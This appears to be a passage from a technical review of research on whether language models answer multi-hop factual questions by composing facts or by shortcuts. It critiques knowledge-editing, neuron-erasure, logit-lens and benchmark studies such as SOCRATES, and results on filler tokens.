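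The last test counts how often the source and answer entities appear together in training text. It measures the opportunity to learn a shortcut but can't show that a model uses one. Developers rarely release their training data, so researchers count in public corpora instead. For their benchmark SOCRATES, Yang, Kassner and colleagues kept only questions whose source and answer never appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They also estimate that 85 percent of the questions in an earlier dataset are prone to shortcuts.

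These tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same question. Ju and colleagues list "Who is the head of state of the country whose citizen is Jerry Rivers?" as a question with little risk of a shortcut, because Rivers and the answer, Donald Trump, never appear together in the corpora they searched. But a model might well answer "Donald Trump" if we asked it for a head of state without mentioning Rivers, so the deletion test would probably remove the question. And if a model kept answering "Donald Trump" after an edit to Rivers's citizenship, the editing test would count a shortcut, even though these corpora contain no text from which the model could have learned it.

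The question "What is the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO?" has the reverse problem. A model can answer "United States" because Twitter is an American company, because many questions about citizenship have that answer, or because it identified the CEO as Jack Dorsey (who held the post when the dataset's facts were collected) and recalled his citizenship. The co-occurrence count in Wikipedia is very high, at 35,435, but we can't tell from it which of the three happened.

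### Shared paragraphs and shared neurons

Ju and colleagues used *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark for knowledge editing. Each item has a set of facts to edit, three wordings of one multi-hop question, and the correct answers before and after the edits. Their version has 3,000 items, with 1,000 each for two-, three- and four-hop questions. They tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and LLaMA-2 (7 billion).

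Ju and colleagues first counted how often the source and answer entities appeared together in English Wikipedia and in a sample of about 10 billion tokens from Dolma, a public training corpus. More than two thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once in Wikipedia, and some more than 10,000 times. The counts from the two corpora had a correlation of 0.74, so they treated Wikipedia as a reasonable stand-in for training data.

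Some of the counts look strange. Fanta and Atlanta, where its manufacturer has its headquarters, are listed as co-occurring 25,834 times in Wikipedia, which seems far too many for a soft drink. The search may have matched the bare string "Fanta", which would also find "fantasy" and "fantastic". The counts are probably still good enough to separate very common pairs from very rare ones.

Next, Ju and colleagues looked for signs that models process multi-hop questions differently from the single-hop questions inside them. They used knowledge neurons, a method from 2022 that scores each MLP neuron by its effect on the probability of the correct answer. If $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal value on a prompt and P(w) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has value w, the score is

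$$\text{Attr}(w) = \frac{\bar{w}}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\left(\frac{k}{m}\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}$$

The method raises the neuron from zero to its normal value in m steps (here 20), measures at each step how strongly the probability responds, and adds up the responses. For a single neuron, the sum approximates P(w̄) − P(0). If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 normally and 0.4 with the neuron at zero, the neuron's score is about 0.3. Ju and colleagues called a neuron crucial if it scored above 0.2.

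They then compared the crucial neurons for the single-hop questions, N_single, with those for the multi-hop question, N_multi:

$$O = \frac{|N_{\text{single}} \cap N_{\text{multi}}|}{|N_{\text{single}}|}$$

If a model answers the multi-hop question by recalling each fact in turn, many of the same neurons should matter in both cases, and O should be high. A low O would suggest that the model answers in a different way, such as by using a shortcut.

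In GPT-J, the overlap was 3.41 percent for entity pairs that co-occur at most ten times in Wikipedia and 2.89 percent for pairs that co-occur more often. With chain of thought, the figures were 3.61 and 3.46 percent. Ju and colleagues conclude that models use more shortcuts when the two entities often appear together, and fewer when they write out their reasoning.

This is thin evidence for a strong conclusion. All the overlaps are tiny, including the overlaps for pairs that supposedly have no shortcut. Ju and colleagues attribute this partly to the denominator, as the two to four single-hop questions have about ten times as many crucial neurons as the multi-hop question. If so, the overlap could not exceed about 10 percent even if every crucial neuron for the multi-hop question were also crucial for a single-hop one. (They define N_single as the neurons that all the single-hop questions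 share, but this explanation makes sense only if it includes the neurons crucial for any of them.)

The gap between frequent and rare pairs also appears at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 in samples of 500 questions. The advantage of chain of thought is not consistent across thresholds, since at 0.1 the overlap for rare pairs was 3.01 percent with chain of thought and 3.09 percent without it. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because Ju and colleagues measured the neurons after the model had written out its reasoning, when the answer was normally already in the text and the model could copy it.

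### Answers that survive an edit

In the study's most important experiment, Ju and colleagues edited the model using three methods. ROME changes the weights of one MLP, and MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. MEND trains a small extra network that turns an ordinary training update into a more targeted one. After each edit, they asked the model the single-hop questions and all three wordings of the multi-hop question, with sixteen worked examples and no written reasoning.

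Ju and colleagues sorted the failures into three groups. In the first, the edit to a single fact had not worked. In the other two, the model answered every single-hop question correctly after the edits but got the multi-hop question wrong. In the second group it gave the old answer, which they counted as a shortcut, and in the third it gave some other wrong answer. The table gives percentages of all 3,000 items, and an item can appear in more than one column because each item has three wordings.

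| Model and method | Single-fact edit failed | Old answer at least once | Old answer all three times | New answer at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 33.0 | 19.0 | 11.9 | 23.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 39.9 | 14.6 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 33.4 | 19.2 | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaMA-2, MEND | 43.6 | 21.0 | 9.6 | 20.0 |
| LLaMA-2, ROME | 25.4 | 24.1 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| LLaMA-2, MEMIT | 32.0 | 21.6 | 10.2 | 12.6 |

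The old answer persisted in 15 to 24 percent of items. Ju and colleagues write that shortcuts cause about 20 percent of failures, but these figures are shares of all items, not of failures. Among items where all the single-fact edits worked, the old answer persisted at least once in roughly 24 to 37 percent. The most common failure was some other wrong answer, in 39 to 58 percent of all items.

Items on which models kept the old answer in all three wordings had the highest average co-occurrence between source and answer. This is consistent with models having learned direct links from text, but frequent pairs also tend to involve famous entities, which models know more about in general. After editing, models gave both more old answers and more correct new ones on pairs that co-occur more than ten times. With ROME on GPT-J, for example, 13.7 percent of items with these pairs had at least one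 new answer, compared with 8.9 percent of all items.

### Old answers from old facts

Ju and colleagues infer a shortcut when an edited model answers the single-hop questions correctly but still gives the old answer to the multi-hop question. Their own example shows why this doesn't follow. It asks for the citizenship of Twitter's CEO after an edit changes Jack Dorsey's citizenship from the United States to Latvia. The edit changes only the second hop, so Dorsey is still the bridge entity. A model that answers "United States" might have linked Twitter directly to the country, but it might also have identified Dorsey and then recalled his old citizenship from a place the edit didn't reach.

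ROME's mathematics makes this second possibility plausible. Let k be the vector inside the chosen MLP that represents Jack Dorsey, W the matrix that turns such vectors into the MLP's output, and v the output that would lead the model to say "Latvia". ROME replaces W with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

where C summarises the vectors that this MLP usually receives. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v, so the MLP now produces "Latvia" for Dorsey. For a vector that has little in common with k, the added term nearly vanishes and the output hardly changes. The edit therefore works only if something close to k arrives at the edited layer.

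Ju and colleagues applied ROME at layer 5 of GPT-J's 28 layers, and MEMIT at layers 3 to 6. The prompt "Jack Dorsey is a citizen of" contains his name, so k is present at layer 5, but the question about Twitter's CEO doesn't name him. If the model works out that the CEO is Dorsey, it may do so only above the edited layer, where the unedited layers can still supply "United States". The model would then have combined two facts correctly, one of them out of date, and Ju and colleagues would count this as a shortcut.

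Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, found evidence that GPT-J uses the bridge entity to answer two-hop prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the logit lens showed the bridge entity most strongly in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. Lowering the scores of the bridge entity's words in that token's hidden state reduced the probability of the answer in layers 17 to 19, but doing the same to an unrelated word did not.

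They then compared edits to the first hop with edits to the second, using PMET, another method that changes early MLPs. The edited model answered 64.3 percent of two-hop questions correctly after first-hop edits and only 2.9 percent after second-hop edits. Before editing, it had answered 50.6 percent of the original questions correctly in the first-hop group and 41.7 percent in the second-hop group. A direct link from source to answer would bypass both facts, so it should resist both kinds of edit. The large difference suggests that most of these failures resulted from the edited fact's position in the chain.

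He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, found the same pattern with ROME at layer 5, the method and layer that Ju and colleagues used on GPT-J. The model answered two-hop questions correctly in 28.3 percent of cases when the edit changed the first hop and 3.9 percent when it changed the second. Editing at layer 20 raised the second-hop figure to 10 percent, but the model was then less likely to give the new fact when asked for it directly in different words.

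He and colleagues also inserted the same fact into six layers at once, which raised accuracy after second-hop edits to 39.8 percent. This gain may not support the explanation based on layers, because the model had also started giving the new fact where it didn't belong. On a separate benchmark, the share of related but unedited facts that the model retained fell from 76.3 percent with one edited layer to 17 percent with six. After a second-hop edit, the inserted entity is the right answer, so a model that overuses it will score well without combining the two hops.

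Zhang and colleagues also measured how often GPT-J gave the old answer on the full set of 3,000 items. Before any edit, it did so for 38.4 percent of the items where the fact to be edited came early in the chain, and for 44.3 percent of those where it came last. PMET edits lowered these rates to 23.6 and 41.9 percent, so editing the last fact barely reduced the old answers.

When they also edited deeper layers, using two-hop prompts, the old answer survived in only 24.3 percent of the items with a late edit. We would expect this if unedited deep layers had been supplying the old answer. But editing with two-hop prompts trains the model to give the new answer to two-hop questions, so it could have overwritten some direct links as well.

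The result with chain-of-thought prompting fits this account badly. The old answer persisted after PMET edits in 43.2 percent of the late-edit items, slightly more than without the prompting. If the model writes out the bridge entity first, the second hop becomes an ordinary one-hop question, so the early edit should take effect. GPT-J, an old model, may not have written useful steps, but neither stale deep layers nor shortcuts obviously explain this result.

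Edits to the first hop are a better test. If the model still answers "Yoko Ono" after an edit replaces Lennon with Bowie, that answer can't come from an unedited fact about Bowie. But it can still come from Lennon if the edit didn't remove him completely. He et al. found that the original answer to an edited fact remained among the model's ten most likely tokens in 46 percent of cases. They suggest that ROME adds a stronger competing signal without erasing the old one. Shi (2026) found in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* that after fine-tuning on a new fact, the hidden state at the bridge often still resembles the old entity.

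We can't separate these cases in Ju and colleagues' figures, which combine edits at different positions in the chain. *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports that only 1,093 of the same 3,000 items have a single edit, and that both facts change in 487 of the 1,000 two-hop questions. The 15 to 24 percent is therefore best read as an upper bound on how often these models kept an old answer through a shortcut, given these editing methods and questions. The true figure could be much lower.

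### Erasing the shortcut

Ju and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts, which could have provided evidence that doesn't depend on the editing test's assumptions. For each item whose pair co-occurs more than ten times, they found the neurons that were crucial to the old answer in all three wordings of the multi-hop question and set them to zero. If these neurons hold a direct link that competes with composition, erasing them should make the old answer rarer and the new one more common. The table again shows the percentage of items in which each answer appeared at least once.

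| Model and method | Old answer before | Old answer after | New answer before | New answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 25.8 | 25.4 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 18.8 | 17.5 | 13.7 | 15.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.9 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 14.1 |
| LLaMA-2, MEND | 31.1 | 21.5 | 25.0 | 23.8 |
| LLaMA-2, ROME | 32.1 | 25.4 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| LLaMA-2, MEMIT | 29.3 | 22.1 | 17.5 | 20.1 |

The old answer became rarer in all six settings, and the new answer became more common in five. In GPT-J, most of the changes were very small. In LLaMA-2, the old answer fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, but the new answer rose by less than 3 points with ROME and MEMIT, and fell slightly with MEND. So in most of the LLaMA-2 cases where erasing the neurons removed the old answer, the model didn't give the correct new one instead. Ju and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the erasure forces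 the model back onto the correct reasoning path, but this happened in few cases at best.

The method also selects any neuron that raises the probability of the old answer on the multi-hop question, whether or not the neuron is specific to a shortcut. This would include neurons that recall the old second fact after the model has worked out the bridge entity, and neurons that help the model output "United States". Setting them to zero should make the old answer less likely whichever route produced it. Ju and colleagues don't report a control that erases the same number of other neurons. Such a control matters because, in Yavuz's experiments on smaller models, zeroing neurons weakened the correct answer even when the neurons' values were almost the same for every question.

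The survey by Pan and colleagues nevertheless summarises the study as finding that editing failures often stem from neurons that store a direct link between the first and last entities. *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) reports a similar drop in old answers from a different intervention, which erases the old single-hop knowledge that remains after an edit. The more of this knowledge the researchers erased, the less often the models returned to the original multi-hop answer, though the researchers warn that erasing too much may weaken a model's reasoning. Since both interventions reduce old answers, a reduction alone doesn't show whether those answers came from a direct link or from the old facts.

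## Correct answers in which no intermediate entity can be found

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without editing a model. They take questions the model already answers correctly and search its hidden states for the bridge entity. If they find no representation of John Lennon while the model processes the Imagine prompt, the model may have gone straight from the song to Yoko Ono, or the search may have missed the representation of Lennon.

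### Antonyms and film directors

Khandelwal and Pavlick searched for bridge entities in 18 two-step tasks. Nine are factual, such as going from a film to its director and then to the director's birth year. Three ask for the antonym of an English word in another language (from "bogus" through "authentic" to "auténtico"), and the other six involve arithmetic, spelling or colours. They left the names of the relations out of their prompts because a phrase like "the performer of" could itself push a model toward composition. Instead, the model gets ten example pairs, such as song titles with years, and then a new title, and has to infer what the years stand for.

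They applied the logit lens to the question's tokens at every layer and noted how high the bridge entity ranked among all possible next tokens. The score for one answer is the best reciprocal rank at any layer ℓ and token i:

$$s = \max_{\ell,\,i}\ \frac{1}{\text{rank}_{\ell,i}(e_2)}$$

If the bridge entity ranks first in the list anywhere in the run, s is 1, and if it never ranks above twentieth, s is at most 0.05. Khandelwal and Pavlick call processing compositional when it has a clear bridge signal and direct when it doesn't. They scored only questions for which the model answered both single steps and the combined question correctly. In Llama 3 3B, the model they studied most closely, 12 of the 18 tasks had at least ten such questions.

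When Llama 3 3B produced a Spanish antonym, the English antonym appeared in the middle of the computation and the Spanish word replaced it later, but when the model produced a director's birth year, the director's name never became readable. Nearly every question in each task followed that task's pattern. Across all tasks, 82 percent of answers scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, and the share was between 77 and 85 percent in four other models. Similar tasks could also differ. For example, adding 10 to a number and doubling it left a different trace from adding 100 and doubling it.

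A task's accuracy was only weakly related to how readable the bridge entity was on average (r² = 0.22). The average signal looked clearer in correct answers than in wrong ones, but Khandelwal and Pavlick think this mostly reflects which tasks fell into each group. Within single tasks, the bridge entity was often readable on questions the model got wrong.

They also tested whether the readable bridge entities affected the answers, by moving hidden states between tasks that share a first step. For example, we could take a state from the run that turns "bogus" into the German for "authentic" and insert it into the run that turns "excessive" into the Spanish for "insufficient". If the state carries the English word "authentic", the second run should move toward "auténtico", which neither prompt asks for. On average, the score of such answers rose by 0.20, while that of the original answer fell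 by 0.95. The effects were smaller on two tasks about companies, but within those tasks they were larger for compositional answers than for direct ones.

This comparison is less informative about the direct answers because Khandelwal and Pavlick inserted the states at the layer and position where bridge entities were typically most readable. If a model represented the director elsewhere or in another form, the insertion would have had little effect.

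The film result shows that Llama 3 3B doesn't always bring the director's name close to the output before giving a year, but the model may still identify the director. The search looks for the first token of the name, which for Martin Scorsese is "Martin", whereas the bridge in the antonym tasks is a single ordinary word. Llama 3 also writes a year in two tokens, such as "194" and "2", and the analysis covers only the first. A film's period is a decent clue to the decade of its director's birth, so the model may need the director mainly for the last digit, which it produces in a later pass.

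A network can also combine the two hops through a state that the logit lens doesn't decode. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer GPT-2 on invented facts and looked for the bridge entity without decoding it. In our example, they would take a middle-layer state from the Imagine prompt and insert it into a prompt about the birthplace of the author of Hamlet. If the model then answers "Liverpool", the state must have represented Lennon in a form that a different second hop could use.

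Such transplants almost never worked while the model was still memorising, but began to work once it could answer new combinations of facts. The logit lens did not detect this change. For facts that were also parts of two-hop training questions, it read the bridge entity correctly in 92 percent of cases before the model could combine facts in new ways and 99 percent afterwards. When Ye and colleagues designed training to favour a readable bridge entity, the model first represented the entity that way but soon stopped. Success did track whether the states for the same bridge entity, reached from different questions, pointed in a similar direction. The model was tiny and its data artificial, but the experiment shows that a model can combine facts without representing the bridge entity in words.

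In ordinary models too, the number of intermediate concepts found depends on the method. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that a trimmed version of the Jacobian lens recovered more of them than the original did from the same model, Qwen3-8B, on five of six tasks. An obvious next step would be to repeat the film task with the trimmed lens.

### One map for two hops

Khandelwal and Pavlick also asked why the bridge entity is readable in some tasks and not in others. Their hypothesis is that some two-step relations are so regular in the model's vector space that one simple operation covers both steps. The simplest candidate is a translation, which adds the same vector t to every source entity:

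$$u_{e_3} \approx \bar{v}_{e_1} + t$$

Here v̄ is the average of the source entity's input vectors, and u is the row of the output matrix for the answer's first token. They fitted t on 100 examples per task and measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and true vectors on the rest. Tasks that the translation fitted better had weaker bridge signals. In Llama 3 3B, the quality of the fit accounted for about two thirds of the variation between tasks (r² = 0.65), and the average r² over five models was 0.66.

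The correlation is strong but is based on 12 points in that model, three of which are the same antonym task in different languages. Measuring the bridge signal with a form of Patchscopes lowered the correlation to 0.30. Replacing the translation with a general linear map gave an average correlation of 0.53 across models, and only 0.28 in Llama 3 8B.

Another partial explanation is that the output vectors for years probably lie close together, so a translation that lands anywhere among them will score well even if the year is wrong. Consistent with this, the bridge signal had an r² of 0.51 with the fit for the second step alone, which has the same answers, but 0.02 with the fit for the first step.

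The idea that one map can cover two hops is sound, however, and easiest to see with landmarks. Suppose that a model represents each landmark by three numbers, of which the first two record its country and the third records something irrelevant. Taq-i Kisra, a ruin in Iraq, is (1, 0, 5), and Mount Rainier National Park in the United States is (0, 1, 2). Matrix A extracts the country, and matrix B turns a country into the output vector for its capital, which is (1, 1) for Baghdad and (1, −1) for Washington:

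$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad BA=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A model could apply A in one layer and B in a later one, which would produce the country as an intermediate result. It could instead have learned the single matrix BA, which maps (1, 0, 5) directly to (1, 1) and (0, 1, 2) to (1, −1). No layer would then produce Iraq as an intermediate result.

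The merged map BA differs from a memorised link between Taq-i Kisra and Baghdad because it contains nothing about the ruin. It also works for a landmark that never appears near its country's capital in the training text, as long as the model has learned which country the landmark is in. If we edit the landmark's vector so that it records the United States, the answer changes to Washington, as it would with composition. But if Iraq moves its capital to Basra and the model updates only B, BA will still give Baghdad for every Iraqi landmark. The merged map therefore behaves like composition when the first fact is edited and like a shortcut when the second is edited. Zhang and colleagues found this asymmetry in GPT-J and explained it by the depth of the edited layer. Merged maps would produce the same pattern, so the asymmetry isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

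The landmark's vector might instead contain Baghdad itself, ready for the last layers to read out. That would be a factual shortcut, because the model would have to store the answer separately for each landmark. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, work out what this costs. If each of N entities has R relations, it has R answers one hop away and R² answers two hops away. A vector that holds all the k-hop answers in their construction needs a dimension that grows as

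$$d = O(R^k \log N + k)$$

With ten relations, each entity's vector needs room for 100 answers at two hops and 1,000 at three. The alternative in the proofs is a layer-by-layer lookup, which keeps the vectors small but requires MLPs whose width grows with the total number of facts. Writing out the intermediate steps avoids both the larger vectors and the wider MLPs.

In another experiment, one-layer transformers trained on 2,048 entities became much less accurate without written steps as the number of hops and relations grew. With written steps, their accuracy stayed nearly perfect even at four hops and sixteen relations. A large model has many layers and doesn't need every combination, so it could store the common ones and look up the rest.

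For pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues have evidence only on single facts. Linear maps from an entity's hidden state recovered many of its attributes in five models, most accurately about 50 to 80 percent of the way through the layers. This makes it plausible that a landmark's state encodes its country linearly, as in the example with BA. But Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test whether the models use these maps. Khandelwal and Pavlick's translation scores don't distinguish a state that encodes the country from one that already encodes the capital.

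### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

In the sequential account, the model forms the bridge entity first and the answer in later layers. Small models trained on artificial facts behave this way. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* examines one in which the bridge entity is already highly probable at the first relation's token by layer 5, and the answer's probability starts to rise at the second relation's token only after that layer. Biran and colleagues describe a similar order in large pretrained models.

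Liu and colleagues found exceptions, which they call layer-order inversion. They kept the two-, three- and four-hop *MQuAKE* questions for which the model answered the whole question and every single-hop question correctly, which left 408 for GPT-J and 1,214 for Llama 3 8B. They applied Patchscopes at the last token of the source entity and at the last token of the question, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared in the generated descriptions. The table compares this layer for the first bridge entity, at the source entity's last token, with that for the final answer, at the question's last token. The last column gives the share of questions on which the answer appeared at an earlier layer, among those where both were decodable.

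| Hops | GPT-J: bridge | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3: bridge | Llama 3: answer | Llama 3: answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% of 258 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% of 185 |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% of 116 |

Only Llama 3 shows an inversion in the averages, and only at four hops. The counts for individual questions are better evidence of inversion, since inversions become steadily more common as the chain gets longer. The answer came first in more than a third of two-hop questions, so the paper's statement that these questions show no inversion holds only for the averages.

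In an inversion, the answer appears in an earlier layer than the bridge entity. Attention in a given layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. For example, if the answer is present at the last token after layer 4 and the bridge entity forms at the source entity's token after layer 6, the early answer can't have come from that bridge entity. If the readings are accurate, the strictly sequential account is therefore wrong for these questions.

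Patchscopes could have missed a bridge entity that appeared earlier but more weakly. In more than half of the two- and four-hop questions, at least one of the two entities was never decodable. Descriptions generated from early layers are also noisy, and Liu and colleagues point out that common names such as countries can appear in them by accident. When they repeated the analysis with only the 10 percent of descriptions most similar to the question, the four-hop inversion in Llama 3 remained.

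But this filter may not remove popular guesses. A question that asks for a continent could cause "Asia" to appear in the description no matter which source entity the question names. Agarwal's swaps on one-hop prompts make this more plausible, because the last token's state in Llama-3-8B began to determine the entity only around layer 20, far above layer 4.

To test whether early activity at the last tokens matters, Liu and colleagues added noise to the source entity's input vector, then copied single activations from the noisy run into a clean one. The drop in the correct answer's probability measures how much the answer depended on the activation. In GPT-J, the effect of early activations at the last tokens and the effect of disturbing attention at the last token in late layers both grew with the number of hops.

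These results fit together less neatly than the paper suggests. The clearest inversions are in Llama 3, where early activity at the last tokens matters little. That activity matters most in GPT-J, where the average order is sequential. Even in GPT-J, the intervention shows only that some information about the source entity had already reached the last tokens, and this may have been the entity's name rather than the answer.

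Liu and colleagues explain all this as recall followed by extraction, which extends Geva and colleagues' account of single facts. The addition is that early layers also bring up associated facts at later tokens, where the words of the question can prompt the final answer directly. They write the probability of the answer as a sum over paths π:

$$P(e_3) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi)\,P(e_3 \mid \pi)$$

One of these paths runs through the bridge entity, and another goes directly to the answer. If the path through Lennon had a weight of 0.6 and gave "Yoko Ono" with probability 0.9, and a direct path had a weight of 0.4 and gave it with probability 0.5, the total probability of that answer would be 0.74. In this account, the sequential pattern in other studies is the path with the most weight, but not the only one. The account fits the Dallas example, but it is so flexible that almost any order of appearance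 would fit it, and Liu and colleagues call their interpretation of the early signal hypothesis-driven.

### Several candidates at once

*Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) suggests that a model can hold several candidate bridge entities and apply the second hop to all of them, rather than looking for just one, as we have assumed so far. The running example is a prompt for the first letter of the colour of a common banana. In the middle layers of Llama 2 13B, "yellow", "brown" and "green" all become active, and the letters y, b and g follow in a similar order.

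They tested this on four models with 6,547 questions about celebrities' countries of birth, such as the country's calling code. For each layer, they recorded the logit-lens scores of 117 countries as a vector A₁, and tried to predict the final scores of all possible answers, A₂, with one matrix per type of question:

$$A_2 \approx Q\,A_1$$

Q doesn't depend on the celebrity. From about two thirds of the way through the layers, the country scores explained more than half of the variance in the final answer scores on average (86 percent for calling codes in Llama 2 13B). On average, the country scores also predicted the final answer scores better than the answers' own scores in the same middle layers did. The ranking of the ten most active countries was closely related to the ranking of their matching answers, which would be surprising if the model had recalled one answer from the celebrity's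 name.

A model could give a correct answer without a clear bridge entity by combining several candidates. Suppose that a celebrity was born in Spain, and a model gives a weight of 0.4 to the United States, 0.3 to France and 0.3 to Spain (the numbers are invented). The calling codes are +1, +33 and +34. If each country passes its weight to the first digit of its code, "3" gets 0.6 and "1" gets 0.4, so the first digit is correct even though the top-ranked country is wrong. A researcher who checked only the top candidate would find the United States and might conclude that the model had used a shortcut. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's scoring, a correct bridge entity in fifteenth place would count as direct processing, even if it and the candidates ranked near it had together produced the answer.

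Shalev and colleagues also asked about 100 invented people, for whom the model can't have memorised an answer. The matrices fitted on real celebrities still explained more than 30 percent of the variance on average, and 61 percent for calling codes, so the relationship between countries and answers can't consist only of stored links for individual celebrities. The model may infer a country from the sound of the name and then look up its code, or the name may activate "Italy" and "3" separately because Italian names, Italy and its calling code occur in the same texts. A correlation between the two sets of scores can't distinguish these explanations, and Shalev and colleagues say they haven't shown causality. Suppressing one candidate country at a time would test this directly. If the model uses the country to find the code, the score for "3" should fall when Spain or France is suppressed and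 stay roughly the same when the United States is.

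## How often models combine two facts when shortcuts are ruled out

Experiments on hidden states can show how a model handled a particular prompt, but they don't reliably measure how often models combine two facts. Researchers can estimate this rate by choosing questions that a shortcut is unlikely to answer and counting how many the model gets right. The estimate depends on how they filter the questions, and a strict filter leaves questions that differ from ordinary ones in ways that also affect the score.

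### SOCRATES

Yang, Kassner and colleagues built the SOCRATES benchmark in November 2024 to measure how often models combine two facts without shortcuts. They removed questions whose entities appear together in documents, questions a model could answer with a popular guess, and questions in which a name hints at the answer, leaving 7,232. The Imagine question would not qualify, because many documents mention both the song and Yoko Ono.

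They measure success with latent composability:

$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{\text{both single facts right, two-hop answer right}}{\text{both single facts right}}$$

The model has to give the two-hop answer without writing any steps. Latent composability is one minus the compositionality gap.

The best model of 2024 reached about 8 percent. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it answered 93 percent of the questions whose single facts it knew. Bad wording therefore doesn't explain the low scores, since the same facts are nearly always enough once the model writes out the bridge entity.

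Accuracy varies widely with the kind of bridge entity, so the overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions. The best models answered about 80 percent of questions correctly when the bridge was a country, but about 5 percent when it was a year. For example, a model that scores 80 percent on country questions and 5 percent on all others would score 8 percent overall if 4 in every 100 questions had a country as the bridge, and 42.5 percent if half of them did.

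Countries may be easier because there are only about 200 of them and texts constantly repeat basic facts about them. Models could also answer such questions using a merged map, like the one from landmarks directly to capitals, and the SOCRATES filters wouldn't exclude this. But Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that models represented the bridge entity more often on types of question with higher composability. This favours hop-by-hop composition over a merged map, although models could represent the entity without using it.

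Without the filters against shortcuts, the scores were about three times as high. The filters also remove questions that are easier for other reasons, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of the unfiltered successes were shortcuts. Entities that appear together in many documents tend to be famous, and models may be better at combining facts they have read many times. The editing experiments by Ju and colleagues give some support to this, since a memorised link to the old answer can't explain why models also gave more correct new answers for frequent pairs.

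The filters could also miss some shortcuts, because developers train on documents that the public corpora lack. Any that remain would matter little for the overall result, since removing them could only lower a score that is already about 8 percent. They would matter more for the country questions, where a few question types account for the high scores.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues also studied when the ability appears in training, using checkpoints from the open model OLMo. In 12 of 13 cases, the model learned the single facts before it could answer the question that combined them. Both composition and memorisation could explain this order. A model can't combine facts it hasn't learned, but a model that memorised all three facts would also usually learn the combination last, because texts state simple facts more often than their combinations. Thirteen cases are too few to say how general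 the pattern is.

### Questions joined by a number

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published results for newer models. His questions connect unrelated subjects, often through a number. For example, one question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The answer is radon, element 86, because Tesla died at 86.

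Greenblatt didn't need to search billions of documents for shortcuts, as was done for SOCRATES, because hardly anybody has a reason to write about Tesla's age at death and radon together. Guessing wouldn't help much either. A model that knew only that most famous people die between 50 and 90 would still have about forty elements to choose from, so it would be right about one time in forty.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-hop questions and 34 percent of the three-hop questions correctly, compared with 31 and 7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The two-hop questions join unrelated facts through a number, which makes them look more like the SOCRATES questions with a year as the bridge than those with a country. Gemini's 60 percent is therefore surprisingly high by the standards of 2024. Its three-hop score was a little over half its two-hop score, about the same proportional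 drop as from adding the second hop, while Opus 4's three-hop score was less than a quarter of its two-hop score.

According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026), Gemini scored 34 percent on three-hop questions after Greenblatt added 300 counting tokens to the prompt, compared with 18 percent without them. These filler tokens carry no information about the question, but the model processes each of them before it answers, which gives it more hidden states to work with.

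Filler tokens give a model room to do several things in parallel, such as looking up the same fact at different positions. Unlike written reasoning, they don't let it send the bridge entity back to the early layers. If the model identifies Tesla's age only in a late layer, only the layers above can use it, because the layers below have already run at every filler token.

Brauer and colleagues tested how filler tokens affect accuracy in the openly available models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their four tasks consists of two-hop questions, such as asking for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The capital is Chandigarh, so the answer is "h". Adding dots after the question raised accuracy from 61 to 70 percent for DeepSeek and from 69 to 75 percent for Kimi, but only from 43 to 47 percent for a third large model, Qwen 3. Filler before the question didn't help on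 any of the tasks, which makes sense because those tokens can't attend to a question that comes after them.

Few texts would link Haryana with the letter "h", so a memorised answer seems unlikely here too. However, guesses are more likely to be right than on Greenblatt's questions, because there are only 26 letters and Indian place names often end in "a" or "r". The second step also involves spelling, which probably draws on different information from a fact such as an atomic number.

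Their method for decoding the hidden states at the filler tokens didn't require knowing the answers in advance. They applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position, subtracted the average over many questions, and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model to interpret. This recovered the intermediate values in 82 to 94 percent of cases across both models and all four tasks. In the letter task, the intermediate value is the bridge entity, such as Chandigarh.

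They also tested whether a model uses the information it stores at the filler tokens. For questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, they copied the stored attention data for these tokens from one question into the model's run on another, which had a different person but the same added number. With 100 dots, the answer to the question the data came from rose from about 96th to about 11th among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time. The copied data therefore carried some information about the first fact, but usually didn't determine the answer.

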